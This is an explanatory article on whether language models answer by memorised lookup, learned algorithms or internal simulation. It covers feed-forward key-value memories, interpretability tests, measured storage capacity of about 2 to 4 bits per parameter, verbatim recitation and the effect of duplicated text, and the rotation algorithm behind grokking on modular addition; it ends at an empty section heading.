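# How the mix of lookup, algorithm and simulation in language models changes with scale, data and architecture

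## What lookup, algorithm and simulation mean inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it. During training, the network predicts the next token of some real text. The training program measures how low a probability the network gave the actual next token, then adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more likely. Nobody enters the rules of addition or the capital of France, so training has to put both into the parameters, and a correct answer does not show how they are represented there.

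A language model might answer a question by retrieving stored content (lookup), by running a procedure it has learned (algorithm), or by keeping an internal model of some system and updating it (simulation). The difference matters most when the question is new, because a stored answer is good for only one case. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a split in the field over this. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that training on text produces a compressed and usable representation of the world, while critics such as Subbarao Kambhampati and Yann LeCun attribute more of the success to approximate retrieval from memorised text. Since a single network can do all three, it is more useful to ask how much each contributes and how those contributions change with the number of parameters, the training data and the architecture. There is no accepted single measure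 of these contributions.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design from 2017. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains how they work. The program cuts the text into tokens. The network's first step is then a lookup, in which each token's number picks out one row of a large table. That row is a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original transformer), to which the network adds information about the token's position.

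From there on, each token has a running vector of fixed length that passes up through the layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. The smallest version of GPT-3 had 12 layers and the largest had 96. The textbook takes this view of the network from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the running activity as a "residual stream" that every component reads from and writes to.

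Each layer has two main parts. One of them, attention, moves information between tokens. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", "it" refers to the chicken, but if "tired" is changed to "wide", "it" refers to the road. The deciding word comes after "it", so when the model processes "it", it may draw on both "chicken" and "road". To do so, the network computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for that token and each earlier one. It turns the match between the query and each key into weights that sum to one, then uses them to take a weighted sum of another set of vectors, called values. Each layer runs many such units, called heads, in parallel. Attention is the only place where one token's vector can affect another's.

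The feed-forward part works on one token's vector at a time and uses the same parameters at every position. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, sets the negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, the network scores the final vector against every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

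### Feed-forward layers as a store of keys and values

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, so if a model stores a great deal, much of it is probably there. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that the arithmetic of such a layer is almost that of a memory. Leaving out constant terms, it is

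FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the incoming vector, kᵢ is a row of the first matrix and vᵢ the matching row of the second. The product x · kᵢ is large when the input resembles the key. The function f sets negative matches to zero. Whatever survives decides how much of the value vᵢ goes into the output. It works like a dictionary in which every entry answers at once, each as loudly as its headword fits. (Attention has keys and values too, but it computes them afresh from the text at hand. Here they are fixed parameters.)

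To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model with 4,096 of these key-value cells in each layer. For each key, they retrieved the 25 training passages that activated it most strongly. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns in the passages and found at least one for every key. The patterns covered 65 to 80 per cent of the passages. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface form; one in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". Patterns in the higher layers concerned meaning; one key in the last layer responded to passages about television shows that had no wording in common.

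The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked next token matched the actual next token in the passage that most activated its key up to 3.5 per cent of the time, which is low but far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance. Some cells matched much more often. One in layer 15 ranked "part" highest, and "part" came next in 92 per cent of the 50 passages that most activated its key.

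But a single cell seldom determined a layer's prediction. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the cells in a layer, or hundreds of them, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every cell in it. Where a cell did agree with the layer, the token was often a very common word such as "the", or the input was only a few tokens long. These may be true cached answers. In the other cases, the layer blended the contributions of many cells. The annotators saw only the strongest triggers of each key, so their labels are little guide to what a half-active key contributes to a blend. Later work still supports the basic picture. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these cells with the output of sparse autoencoders, extra networks that researchers train to break a model's activity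 into readable pieces, and finds the cells nearly as interpretable.

*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that any linear layer trained by gradient descent, the standard training method, can be described exactly as a key-value store over its training data. Each training step adds to the layer's weight matrix a product of two vectors, the input at that step and an error signal. For a new input, the trained matrix therefore gives the untrained matrix's output plus a sum of all the old error signals, each weighted by how closely its training input resembles the new one. The old inputs act as keys and the error signals as values. This is true whether the layer has memorised names or learned to add, so the key-value form alone does not show that two-thirds of a transformer is a lookup table. Whether a key is part of a lookup or a procedure depends on what it responds to. A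 key that fires for one athlete's name belongs to a lookup, while a key that fires whenever two final digits sum to more than nine looks more like a step in a procedure.

### One sum, three methods

*Lookup* means producing an output by retrieving stored content specific to that input. For example, a model could answer 47 + 38 by storing the answer to every sum of two two-digit numbers. There are 90 two-digit numbers, so it would need 90 × 90 = 8,100 entries. Lookup takes more parameters as the number of entries grows, and the entry for 47 + 38 does not help with 47 + 39.

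A schoolchild instead adds one column at a time. Seven and eight make fifteen, so the child writes 5 and carries 1. Four, three and the carried 1 make eight, so the answer is 85. This method needs a table of the 100 sums of single digits, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and a rule for carrying. Longer numbers take more steps but use the same table. Using such a method is *algorithmic computation*, which means producing an output by a learned procedure that also works on inputs never seen in training.

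Now picture an abacus, and a model that represents one internally. It sets the tens column to 4 and the ones column to 7. Eight more on the ones column makes fifteen, so ten beads come off and one goes onto the tens, which now stands at 5; three more bring it to 8. *Simulation-like computation* means keeping internal variables that stand for the parts of some system and updating them as the system changes. The answer is again 85, but more is available along the way. Someone could stop halfway and ask what the tens column shows, or take two beads off, or suppose that the ones column has jammed, and the same internal state would serve for all of it. (Simulation in this sense is distinct from a model's imitation of characters or authors, which some writers on AI also call simulation.)

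A model might also use a fourth, less tidy method, which is to combine many *heuristics*, rules that each apply to only some inputs. For example, a number in the forties plus a number in the thirties is between 70 and 88, and a number ending in 7 plus a number ending in 8 ends in 5. Together these rules leave 75 and 85, and one more narrow rule could decide between them. A large enough collection of heuristics will get most sums right, and it lies between lookup and algorithm. Experiments are needed to find out which method a real pretrained model uses for sums.

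The borders between lookup, algorithm and simulation are not sharp. The schoolchild's procedure includes a lookup table of 100 digit sums, and the size of that table depends on the base. In binary the table has only four entries, but a number up to 99 takes as many as seven columns. In base 100 the table has 10,000 entries, but every number up to 99 fits in one column, so adding two of them takes a single lookup. A larger base therefore needs more storage but fewer steps. The border between algorithm and simulation is also blurred, since moving an abacus's beads by rule is an algorithm. The abacus differs from other algorithms because its variables correspond to the parts of something and stay available for other questions.

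Jacob Andreas of MIT has proposed a similar scale for models of the world, in which each level can be used to answer questions that the one below cannot. Mitchell retells it with the solar system as the example. The lowest level is a table of memorised answers. A map of the planets can be used to answer more questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show where they will be relative to one another at other points in their orbits. Predicting what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five per cent heavier requires a simulator that includes gravity. A network may be at different levels for different subjects.

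### How to tell them apart

The obvious way to tell lookup from an algorithm is to test the model on a kind of input it has not met. A table of two-digit sums, for example, has no entries for three-digit ones. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using artificial sentences full of "every", "no" and "not". One was BERT, a pretrained transformer, and the other was an LSTM, an older design, which started from random parameters. Both were close to perfect on the training sentences, at 99.99 and 99.42 per cent, but on a test set that required the general rule, BERT scored 88.5 per cent and the LSTM 46.3.

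A good score proves more when the test inputs differ more from the training data. Mitchell describes a skin cancer image classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs, because the malignant lesions in its data more often had one beside them. Test photographs from the same collection would not have exposed this. Another system seemed to play the video game Breakout skillfully until researchers moved the paddle a few pixels. Similarly, a model that has seen nine-tenths of the 8,100 sums might get the rest right using only heuristics. A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model uses a lookup table either, because even a faithful simulation of a three-column abacus gets 999 + 1 wrong.

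Researchers therefore also examine the network's internal activity. If a network adds by the school method, for example, it should be possible to read a carry from that activity. They usually look for such a quantity with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict it from the activity. A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information. Geiger and colleagues construct a simple network in which a probe finds information that plays no part in producing the output. It also doesn't prove that the network worked the information out, because the information may already have been in the input. In *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) note that counts of which words occur together already contain rough information about geography and social relations. They propose trying an equally simple probe on the raw input,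 and crediting the network with having learned the structure only if that probe fails. They also decline to infer an internal model from perfect performance, since a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored list of move sequences. Their criteria cover only whether a network represents a state, but simulation-like computation must also update that state.

To test whether a network uses a variable, changing it gives better evidence than reading it. Geiger and colleagues explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, under the hypothesis that it first computes the sum of the first two at some location. An experimenter runs the network on 4, 5, 6 and copies the activity at that location, which should encode 9, then pastes it into the same location during a run on 1, 2, 3. If the hypothesis is right, the output will be 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. The equivalent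 test for the school method would copy the carry from 47 + 38 into 42 + 31, which should change the answer from 73 to 83. When Geiger and colleagues made such swaps in their sentence-judging networks, BERT partly matched the logical structure behind the data and the LSTM showed no match, in line with the test scores.

The problem is that researchers are free to choose where the network holds its variable and in what code. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the translation between network activity and variables can be arbitrarily complicated. In the paper's experiments, the swaps succeeded 100 per cent of the time even on untrained language models with random parameters, in a task that involved working out which of two people named in a sentence receives something. Restricting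 the translation to linear maps avoids this problem, but it assumes that networks store their variables linearly, which some evidence contradicts. The paper also found that a simpler translation sufficed as training went on. A match through a simple map is therefore still informative, but nobody has a principled rule for how simple the map must be.

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts by an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, concludes that pure lookup should look different under this kind of inspection, because there should be nothing to find. The team studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, produces the right sport for each of 1,500 athletes. They traced the task to five feed-forward layers with about 50,000 neurons by using ablation, which means silencing parts of a network to see what fails. They could not explain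 how those layers produce the answer.

In the fourth post, the Google DeepMind team argues that they should have expected this result. In a pure memorisation task, past examples do not help with new ones, beyond showing which answers are common. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers, for example, barely helps to predict Donovan Mitchell's team. If an intermediate quantity inside a network solving such a task were both shared by many athletes and informative about the answer, it would help with athletes not yet seen, and the task would not be pure memorisation. Every intermediate quantity is therefore either irrelevant to the answer, like "the first name is George", or an arbitrary mixture, such as three parts "is LeBron James" to one part "is Aaron Judge". Such mixtures have no shorter description, so the only complete account of the computation is the list of inputs and outputs.

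The argument is nearly true by definition. It explains why no carry-like variable turns up in a lookup, but failing to find such a variable doesn't show that the model is using a lookup, because the search may have been poor. Recalling real facts is also rarely pure lookup. The last part of an athlete's name, on its own, predicts the sport better than an uninformed guess. English plurals are a clearer example, because adding "s" works most of the time but the plural of "child" has to be memorised. The team calls this memorisation with rules of thumb, and the rules of thumb can involve meaningful variables.

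Counting bits requires no interpretation. If the 8,100 answers followed no pattern, each would be one of 179 possible values (20 to 198), or about 7.5 bits, and the table would take about 60,600 bits. By the same calculation, the 100 digit sums take about 425 bits. A model that holds tens of thousands of bits about its training examples is evidently storing them. But the count depends on what one takes to be the pattern. To someone who already has the rule of addition, the full table contains no information, and a memorised table and a learned rule give identical outputs on those 8,100 sums. The Google DeepMind team makes the related point that, over any finite set of inputs, each neuron can be described exactly as a table of its own outputs, and the network as a sum of such tables, even when the network generalises perfectly. A bit count measures how much information a model holds about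 its examples, but not how the model uses that information.

A more reliable test is how the number of parameters a network needs grows with the number of cases. Going from two-digit to three-digit addition multiplies the full table of sums by a hundred, to 810,000 entries, and ten-digit addition would need about 8 × 10¹⁹. The table for adding single digits stays at 100 entries. An experimenter can train networks of several sizes on more and more cases and see whether the number of parameters needed keeps climbing or levels off. This takes many training runs, so it suits small, purpose-built models better than a large existing one. It also works only when the network has little spare capacity, because a network that is below its limit of a few bits per parameter can store a longer table without needing more parameters.

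A shallow slope doesn't prove that a model uses an algorithm either. The Google DeepMind team imagines a set of points, each with a colour and a shape to memorise, in which blue points are nearly always circles and red ones nearly always crosses. Neither property can be worked out from a point's position, but storing the two together should take less capacity than storing each separately. Many facts about the world are correlated in this way. Someone's birthplace, for example, helps predict their first language. The capacity needed to store such facts can therefore grow more slowly than the number of facts, even if the model only looks them up. A large set of heuristics that each work for a few hundred sums would also make the slope shallower.

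## How much a model can store, and what happens when the data exceed it

Capacity, the greatest amount of information about its training data that a model can store, limits how much of the model's work can be lookup. A network with room for a few thousand bits cannot hold 8,100 separate answers to two-digit sums, so if it gets them right it must be using something shorter than the table. To apply this argument to a real model, a researcher needs to know how many bits the model can hold, and how many of the bits it does hold concern particular training examples. Morris and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to estimate both in *How much can language models memorize?*

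The information a model holds about its training data can be divided into two parts. *Unintended memorisation* is information about the particular dataset, such as the phone number in one advertisement. *Generalisation* is information about the process that produced the data, such as the way people usually write phone numbers.

### Measuring memorisation with code lengths

The method treats a language model as a text compressor. An arithmetic coder, a standard compression program, can use any model's predictions to compress a text, and a token that the model gave probability p takes up −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The code length of a text x is the sum over all its tokens, ℓ(x) = −log₂ p(x). A model that has stored a text gives it a high probability, so the code is short.

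But a short code does not prove that the model has stored the text. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, imagine an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words anyway, so the English speaker has more to memorise. To allow for this, Morris and colleagues compare the trained model with a reference model, which stands for the general pattern of the data:

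unintended memorisation of x ≈ max(0, ℓ_ref(x) − ℓ(x))

Suppose a passage has 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. A code that treats every token as equally likely uses 11 bits per token, or 220 in all. If the reference model encodes the passage in 70 bits and the trained model encodes it in 50, the trained model holds 20 bits of information specific to this passage. The other 150 bits saved count as generalisation.

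How much a model is judged to have memorised depends on the reference it is compared with. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRAP* that most memorisation scores in the literature are based on this same comparison, with different references. If the reference guesses at random, everything the model knows about English grammar counts as memorised. If the reference is a general language model, grammar no longer counts, but knowledge of a specialist subject still may. The paper's reference is a second model trained on the other half of the same corpus, so anything that can be learned from either half cancels out.

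Random strings avoid the problem. If a program draws every token independently and with equal probability, there is no pattern to learn, the right reference is known exactly, and every bit saved must come from storage. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) reproduced the method in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, using 64-token strings from a vocabulary of 2,048, which hold 704 bits each. As a check, they scored strings the models had never seen and found less than a quarter of a bit of apparent memorisation per string.

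Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of random strings. The amount of information a model stored grew with the dataset at first, then levelled off. This maximum was proportional to the model's size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. It was 3.51 bits per parameter when the parameters were 16-bit numbers and 3.83 when they were 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision increased storage by only 9 per cent.

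### Why estimates of capacity differ

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had arrived at a lower figure, about 2 bits per parameter, using invented biographies. Their program gave each person a name, a pronoun, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major and an employer, all chosen at random, and wrote them up in English sentences. Leaving out the name, there are 2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 possible combinations, so each person's details hold about 47.6 bits. For N people, they credited a model with

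N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂) bits

where N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ is the number of possible combinations of details, and p₁ and p₂ are the model's losses on the names and the details. A model that knows every detail has p₂ = 0 and gets the full 47.6 bits per person. One that guesses evenly among the combinations has p₂ = ln S₀, and the second term vanishes.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models reached 2 bits stored per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter.

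Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter comes from what each experiment counts. Morris and colleagues count every token of random strings. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the tokens that carry facts, although the network also uses parameters to store the sentences around them, and their formula gives a lower bound on the information the parameters store. The facts they count are also more useful, because after some further training their models could answer questions such as "What is Anya Forger's birthday?", whereas a model that has stored a random string can only repeat it.

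Measured capacity also rises with longer training. Tan and colleagues trained all the parameters of a 2.2-million-parameter model on random strings and measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. Capacity was still growing by a few per cent with each doubling of the number of steps. The figure of 3.6 is therefore best read as the result of a certain kind of training, and a longer run might have raised it a little.

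Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, object on similar grounds to the training budget used by Morris and colleagues. Morris and colleagues fixed the number of steps and the batch size, so models trained on larger datasets processed each example fewer times. Basareh and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on every fact at every step, for up to 40,000 steps, and searched widely for good training settings. Their facts were random triples of the form "Paris, capital of, France". For each number of facts, they looked for the narrowest network that could learn all of them.

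The headline result from Basareh and colleagues covers only the parameters in the network's attention and feed-forward layers. These grew far more slowly than the number of facts, because the width of the network had to grow only with the logarithm of that number. At 49,920 facts, 4,617 such parameters were enough. But every entity in the experiment had its own token, so the table that gives each token its vector had 16,643 rows of 19 numbers at that size. That is about 316,000 parameters, or 99 per cent of the network. When Basareh and colleagues counted all the parameters, they got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest datasets, with signs of levelling off.

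Estimates from quite different experiments mostly fall between 2 and 4 bits per parameter if training is long enough, but the figure depends on the set-up. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured only 0.785 bits per parameter in small two-layer transformers that had to memorise random answers to four-token equations.

Attention layers can store facts as feed-forward layers do, though apparently less easily. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed all the feed-forward layers, which look like key-value memories, their models still stored about 2 bits per remaining parameter after 1,000 showings. After 100 showings, removing them cut capacity per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5. Tan and colleagues compared adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model, and found that adapters on feed-forward layers stored about 1.5 times as much as equally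 large ones on attention layers.

### When the text outgrows the model

On real text, which has patterns to learn, unintended memorisation peaks instead of levelling off. Morris and colleagues trained models on increasing amounts of text and found that it rose until it filled the model's capacity, then fell as they added more text.

The loss on unseen text followed *double descent*, a curve that falls, rises and then falls again. The second fall began at about the same point, when the information in the dataset exceeded the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues also prompted the models with the beginnings of passages from the deduplicated training text and checked whether the models continued them word for word. With a large enough dataset, the success rate on training passages converged to the rate on unseen passages. A verbatim continuation was then no longer evidence of a stored copy,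 since the models could produce one by prediction alone.

Morris and colleagues conjecture that a model with a full memory generalises because it can no longer store examples separately and has to share information between them, and that what the examples share is the general pattern. For instance, a network without room for all the two-digit sums could save space by storing the 100 sums of two single digits and a carrying rule. The conjecture fits the timing of the peak, but the experiments do not show the sharing itself.

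Later evidence suggests that a full memory is at most one of the reasons models generalise. Song and Ye trained small transformers on half of all possible division problems modulo a prime number. The smallest models that solved the other half had slightly too little estimated capacity to memorise their training answers, as one would expect from the conjecture. But somewhat larger models, which had more than enough capacity, also generalised straight away.

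Song and Ye's explanation is that training finds whichever solution it can reach sooner, and that memorising is slow when the data take up much of the model's capacity. In their experiments with random answers, memorising the data took about 12 × e^(11.1f) passes through them, where f is the fraction of capacity that the data require. That is about 37 passes when the data need a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when they need half. A small model may therefore find the rule before it has finished memorising, while a larger one memorises first and may generalise only much later, a delay called grokking. The point at which memorising and finding the rule were equally fast only roughly predicted where consistent grokking began, with a systematic offset.

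What a model stores also depends on whether it can find the rule. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues gave pretrained models further training on invented job applications, each with a portal number computed from six details in the file. The rule for computing it ranged from a small lookup table to a six-term formula in modular arithmetic. When the rule was easy, the models learned it within a few passes through the data and memorised almost nothing about individual applicants. When it was too hard, they memorised each applicant's number by name. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, enough to store roughly 250 million bits at 3.6 bits per parameter, so a shortage of space is unlikely to explain why it learned the easy rule.

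A poorly trained model may fail to use even a simple regularity in its data. Basareh and colleagues also tested facts that came in mirrored pairs, such as "A is B's sibling" and "B is A's sibling". With thorough tuning, these facts fit in a narrower network than the same number of random facts did. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, this advantage disappeared. The same architecture and data can therefore produce more or less lookup, depending on how well the training works.

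### What the figure implies for a large model

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. If it is trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is about one bit for every 500 tokens, so the model cannot be a lookup table of its training data. For most of that text, its good predictions must come from patterns that many passages share.

This is a long extrapolation. An eight-billion-parameter model is 400 times the size of the largest model in the random-string experiments, and nobody has measured the capacity of a model that large by filling it with random data. The capacity for isolated facts may also be smaller than this estimate. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that it is orders of magnitude below the raw parameter count, because structured knowledge takes up much of the space and standard training techniques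 discourage pure memorisation.

Allen-Zhu and Li found a further loss when useful facts were mixed with junk. With seven junk tokens for every useful one, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when each fact was shown 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 when each was shown 1,000 times. Starting every useful passage with a special marker, much as a web address marks text from Wikipedia, reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold.

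An average of 0.002 bits per token is also compatible with perfect recall of long passages. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They slid a 100-token window through each book, gave the model the first 50 tokens, and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability exceeded 0.1 per cent. That threshold is stricter than it sounds because it requires an average probability of about 87 per cent for each token. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that Cooper and colleagues could regenerate nearly the whole book from its first few words.

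A book would take up very little of the capacity of a model with 70 billion parameters. One copy of *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, which is about 2.2 million bits uncompressed, at eight bits per character. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model would have room for more than 100,000 times as much.

### Why larger models recite more

Recitation appears to increase with model size, even when the training text far exceeds capacity. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied the GPT-Neo family, four models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text. They took about 500,000 sequences from the Pile, prompted each model with all but the last 50 tokens, and checked whether it produced those 50 exactly. Each tenfold increase in model size raised the success rate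 by 19 percentage points.

A larger model might complete more of these sequences because it predicts text better in general. Carlini and colleagues tested this by giving the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on a different collection. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent of the sequences, mostly things like number series and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 per cent. GPT-2's scores also did not grow with size. Using GPT-2 as a rough reference model suggests that general predictive ability does not explain most of GPT-Neo's recitation.

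The 19 points were measured on a deliberately skewed sample, though. Carlini and colleagues chose equal numbers of sequences from each level of duplication, which heavily over-represented passages that occurred hundreds of times in the Pile. They estimated that the 6-billion-parameter model had memorised at least 1 per cent of the whole training set. The results also depended on prompt length, with the same model reciting 33 per cent of the sample after 50 tokens of context and 65 per cent after 450.

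A model can recite more bits of raw text than it can store. One per cent of 825 gigabytes is 66 billion bits, about three times the capacity of a model with 6 billion parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter. This is possible because many of the recited passages are copies of one another, and because the model needs to store only the parts of a passage that it could not otherwise predict.

Size also affects how memorisation proceeds during training. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and measured how often the model's top prediction was the actual next token of the training text. Larger models needed fewer passes to reach 90 per cent accuracy, reached higher accuracy before their loss on unseen text began to rise, and forgot less of a passage afterwards. The paper counts every correct prediction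 as memorisation, though some come from ordinary skill at prediction. Song and Ye's formula suggests why actual memorisation would also speed up with size: the same data take up a smaller fraction of a larger model.

Larger models usually memorise more, though recent work has found exceptions. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports less verbatim memorisation at 1 billion parameters than at 3 billion in matched Llama models, which fits the pattern. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that size had no consistent effect when they fine-tuned models of different sizes on sensitive records and stopped each one when its loss on held-out records was lowest. In runs that continued past that point, memorisation kept rising until training had lasted about ten times as long.

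The training objective can also weaken the link. *Apertus* (2025) describes models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters trained with Goldfish loss, which leaves selected tokens out of the loss calculation. Neither model reproduced planted passages from Project Gutenberg books, even when the passages appeared 128 times in training. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter on three-digit addition with supervised fine-tuning and with a form of reinforcement learning. Both versions reached the same accuracy, but the supervised one stored about three times as much information about its particular training examples.

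### The effect of repeated text

Repetition largely explains how recitation can grow with size even though the average model stores so little per token. Suppose that storing a passage takes 150 bits beyond what the model could predict. If the passage occurs once in the training text, storing it lowers the total loss by 150 bits. If it occurs 100 times, the same storage lowers the loss by 15,000 bits. Training should therefore favour repeated passages, and a larger model has room to store passages that are repeated less often. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but it fits the experiments. Morris and colleagues found that extraction fell to the rate for unseen text when they removed duplicates. Carlini and colleagues, who looked specifically for duplicated passages, found a great deal of extraction.

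In Carlini and colleagues' sample, the share of sequences that a model recited rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites another study from 2022 in which memorisation grew faster than the number of copies. In both studies, models seldom memorised passages with only a few copies. Carlini and colleagues' models still recited some of these, so removing duplicates reduces recitation without ending it. According to the literature review in *FictionalQA* (2025), larger models need fewer repetitions to memorise a passage, and removing duplicates often improves a model's general performance.

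In ordinary web text, the effect of repetition on memorization is hard to separate from that of content, because a passage that appears often may also be easy to predict. To separate them, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted book extracts, invented biographies and test questions into the training data, randomly assigning each to appear between 0 and 256 times. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Memorization depended on how often a passage appeared relative to the size of the corpus, so more data weakened the memory of a passage even when the number of copies stayed the same. For example, a password that appeared once in the smaller corpus left a stronger trace than the same password in the larger one.

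The timing of a passage in training may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. Wei and colleagues found that models could forget passages that appeared only early in training, and they recommend placing sensitive data there. *Apertus* reports a possible opposite effect, with slightly stronger traces of passages from the first 9 trillion tokens than from the next 3 trillion.

The apparent effect of repetition on memorisation also depends on how memorisation is measured. Ghosh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on strings from an artificial language and tracked a common, a less common and a rare one. When they counted a string as memorised once its loss fell below a fixed threshold, the model memorised the common string first, after 6 passes, and the rare one last, after 12. They then applied a stricter test, counting a string as memorised only once the model did better on it than it ever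 could by learning from all the other strings. The order reversed because common strings shared more of their structure with the rest of the language, so the model could lower its loss on them further before it had to memorise anything.

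## Modular addition, where a memorised table gives way to an algorithm

A network with enough capacity to memorise its training data may still learn to compute the answers. The best-studied example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 is 1 modulo 12, and 100 + 38 is 25 modulo 113. The task is small enough for researchers to list every possible question, hold some back from training, and work out what the trained network does.

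Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of tables like this. The networks had two layers and about 400,000 parameters outside the embedding table. Each number was a single token with no visible digits, so the networks had to learn how the numbers were related from the equations alone. In the best-known run, on division modulo 97, the network trained on half the table and got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. It showed little sign of generalising to the other half until step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to get nearly all of that half right. The name grokking for this kind of delay comes from this paper.

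The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues measured this on a related task, combining rearrangements of five objects. When the networks trained on about 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one percentage point increased the time they needed to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With large training sets the delay mostly disappeared. For some tables, such as the one for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorised, even when they trained on 95 per cent of the entries.

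### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes after it has generalised. Their main network was a one-layer transformer that added modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and its test accuracy approached 100 per cent after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

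The network adds by rotation, as if the numbers 0 to 112 were evenly spaced points on a circle, about 3.19 degrees apart. The angles for 100 and 38 are about 318.6 and 121.1 degrees, which add up to about 439.6. That is one full turn plus 79.6 degrees, which is the angle for 25, so the network needs no separate rule for wrapping round.

A transformer has no direct way to add angles, so it works with coordinates. First, the embedding table turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how far round the circle each step goes. Next, the attention and feed-forward layers combine the two numbers with the identities taught in school trigonometry:

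cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the output matrix gives every candidate answer c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This is largest, at 1, when c is the correct answer.

With k = 1 alone, the neighbours of the correct answer would score 0.998, barely below the correct answer's score of 1. The network uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn, but at k = 35 the same answer scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer gets 5 points and this wrong one gets about 1.4.

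Nanda and colleagues checked this account by ablation. The loss rose significantly when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's output, but fell by 70 per cent when they removed everything else, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful.

The procedure works on pairs that were not in the training data, which makes it algorithmic computation, but it still begins and ends with a lookup. The network stores a position for each of the 113 numbers and could do nothing with a 114th. The saving is in how storage grows. A table of answers modulo p has p² entries, while the rotation method needs positions for only p numbers. (Similar trigonometric features also turn up in large pretrained models.)

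### Seeing the algorithm before the jump

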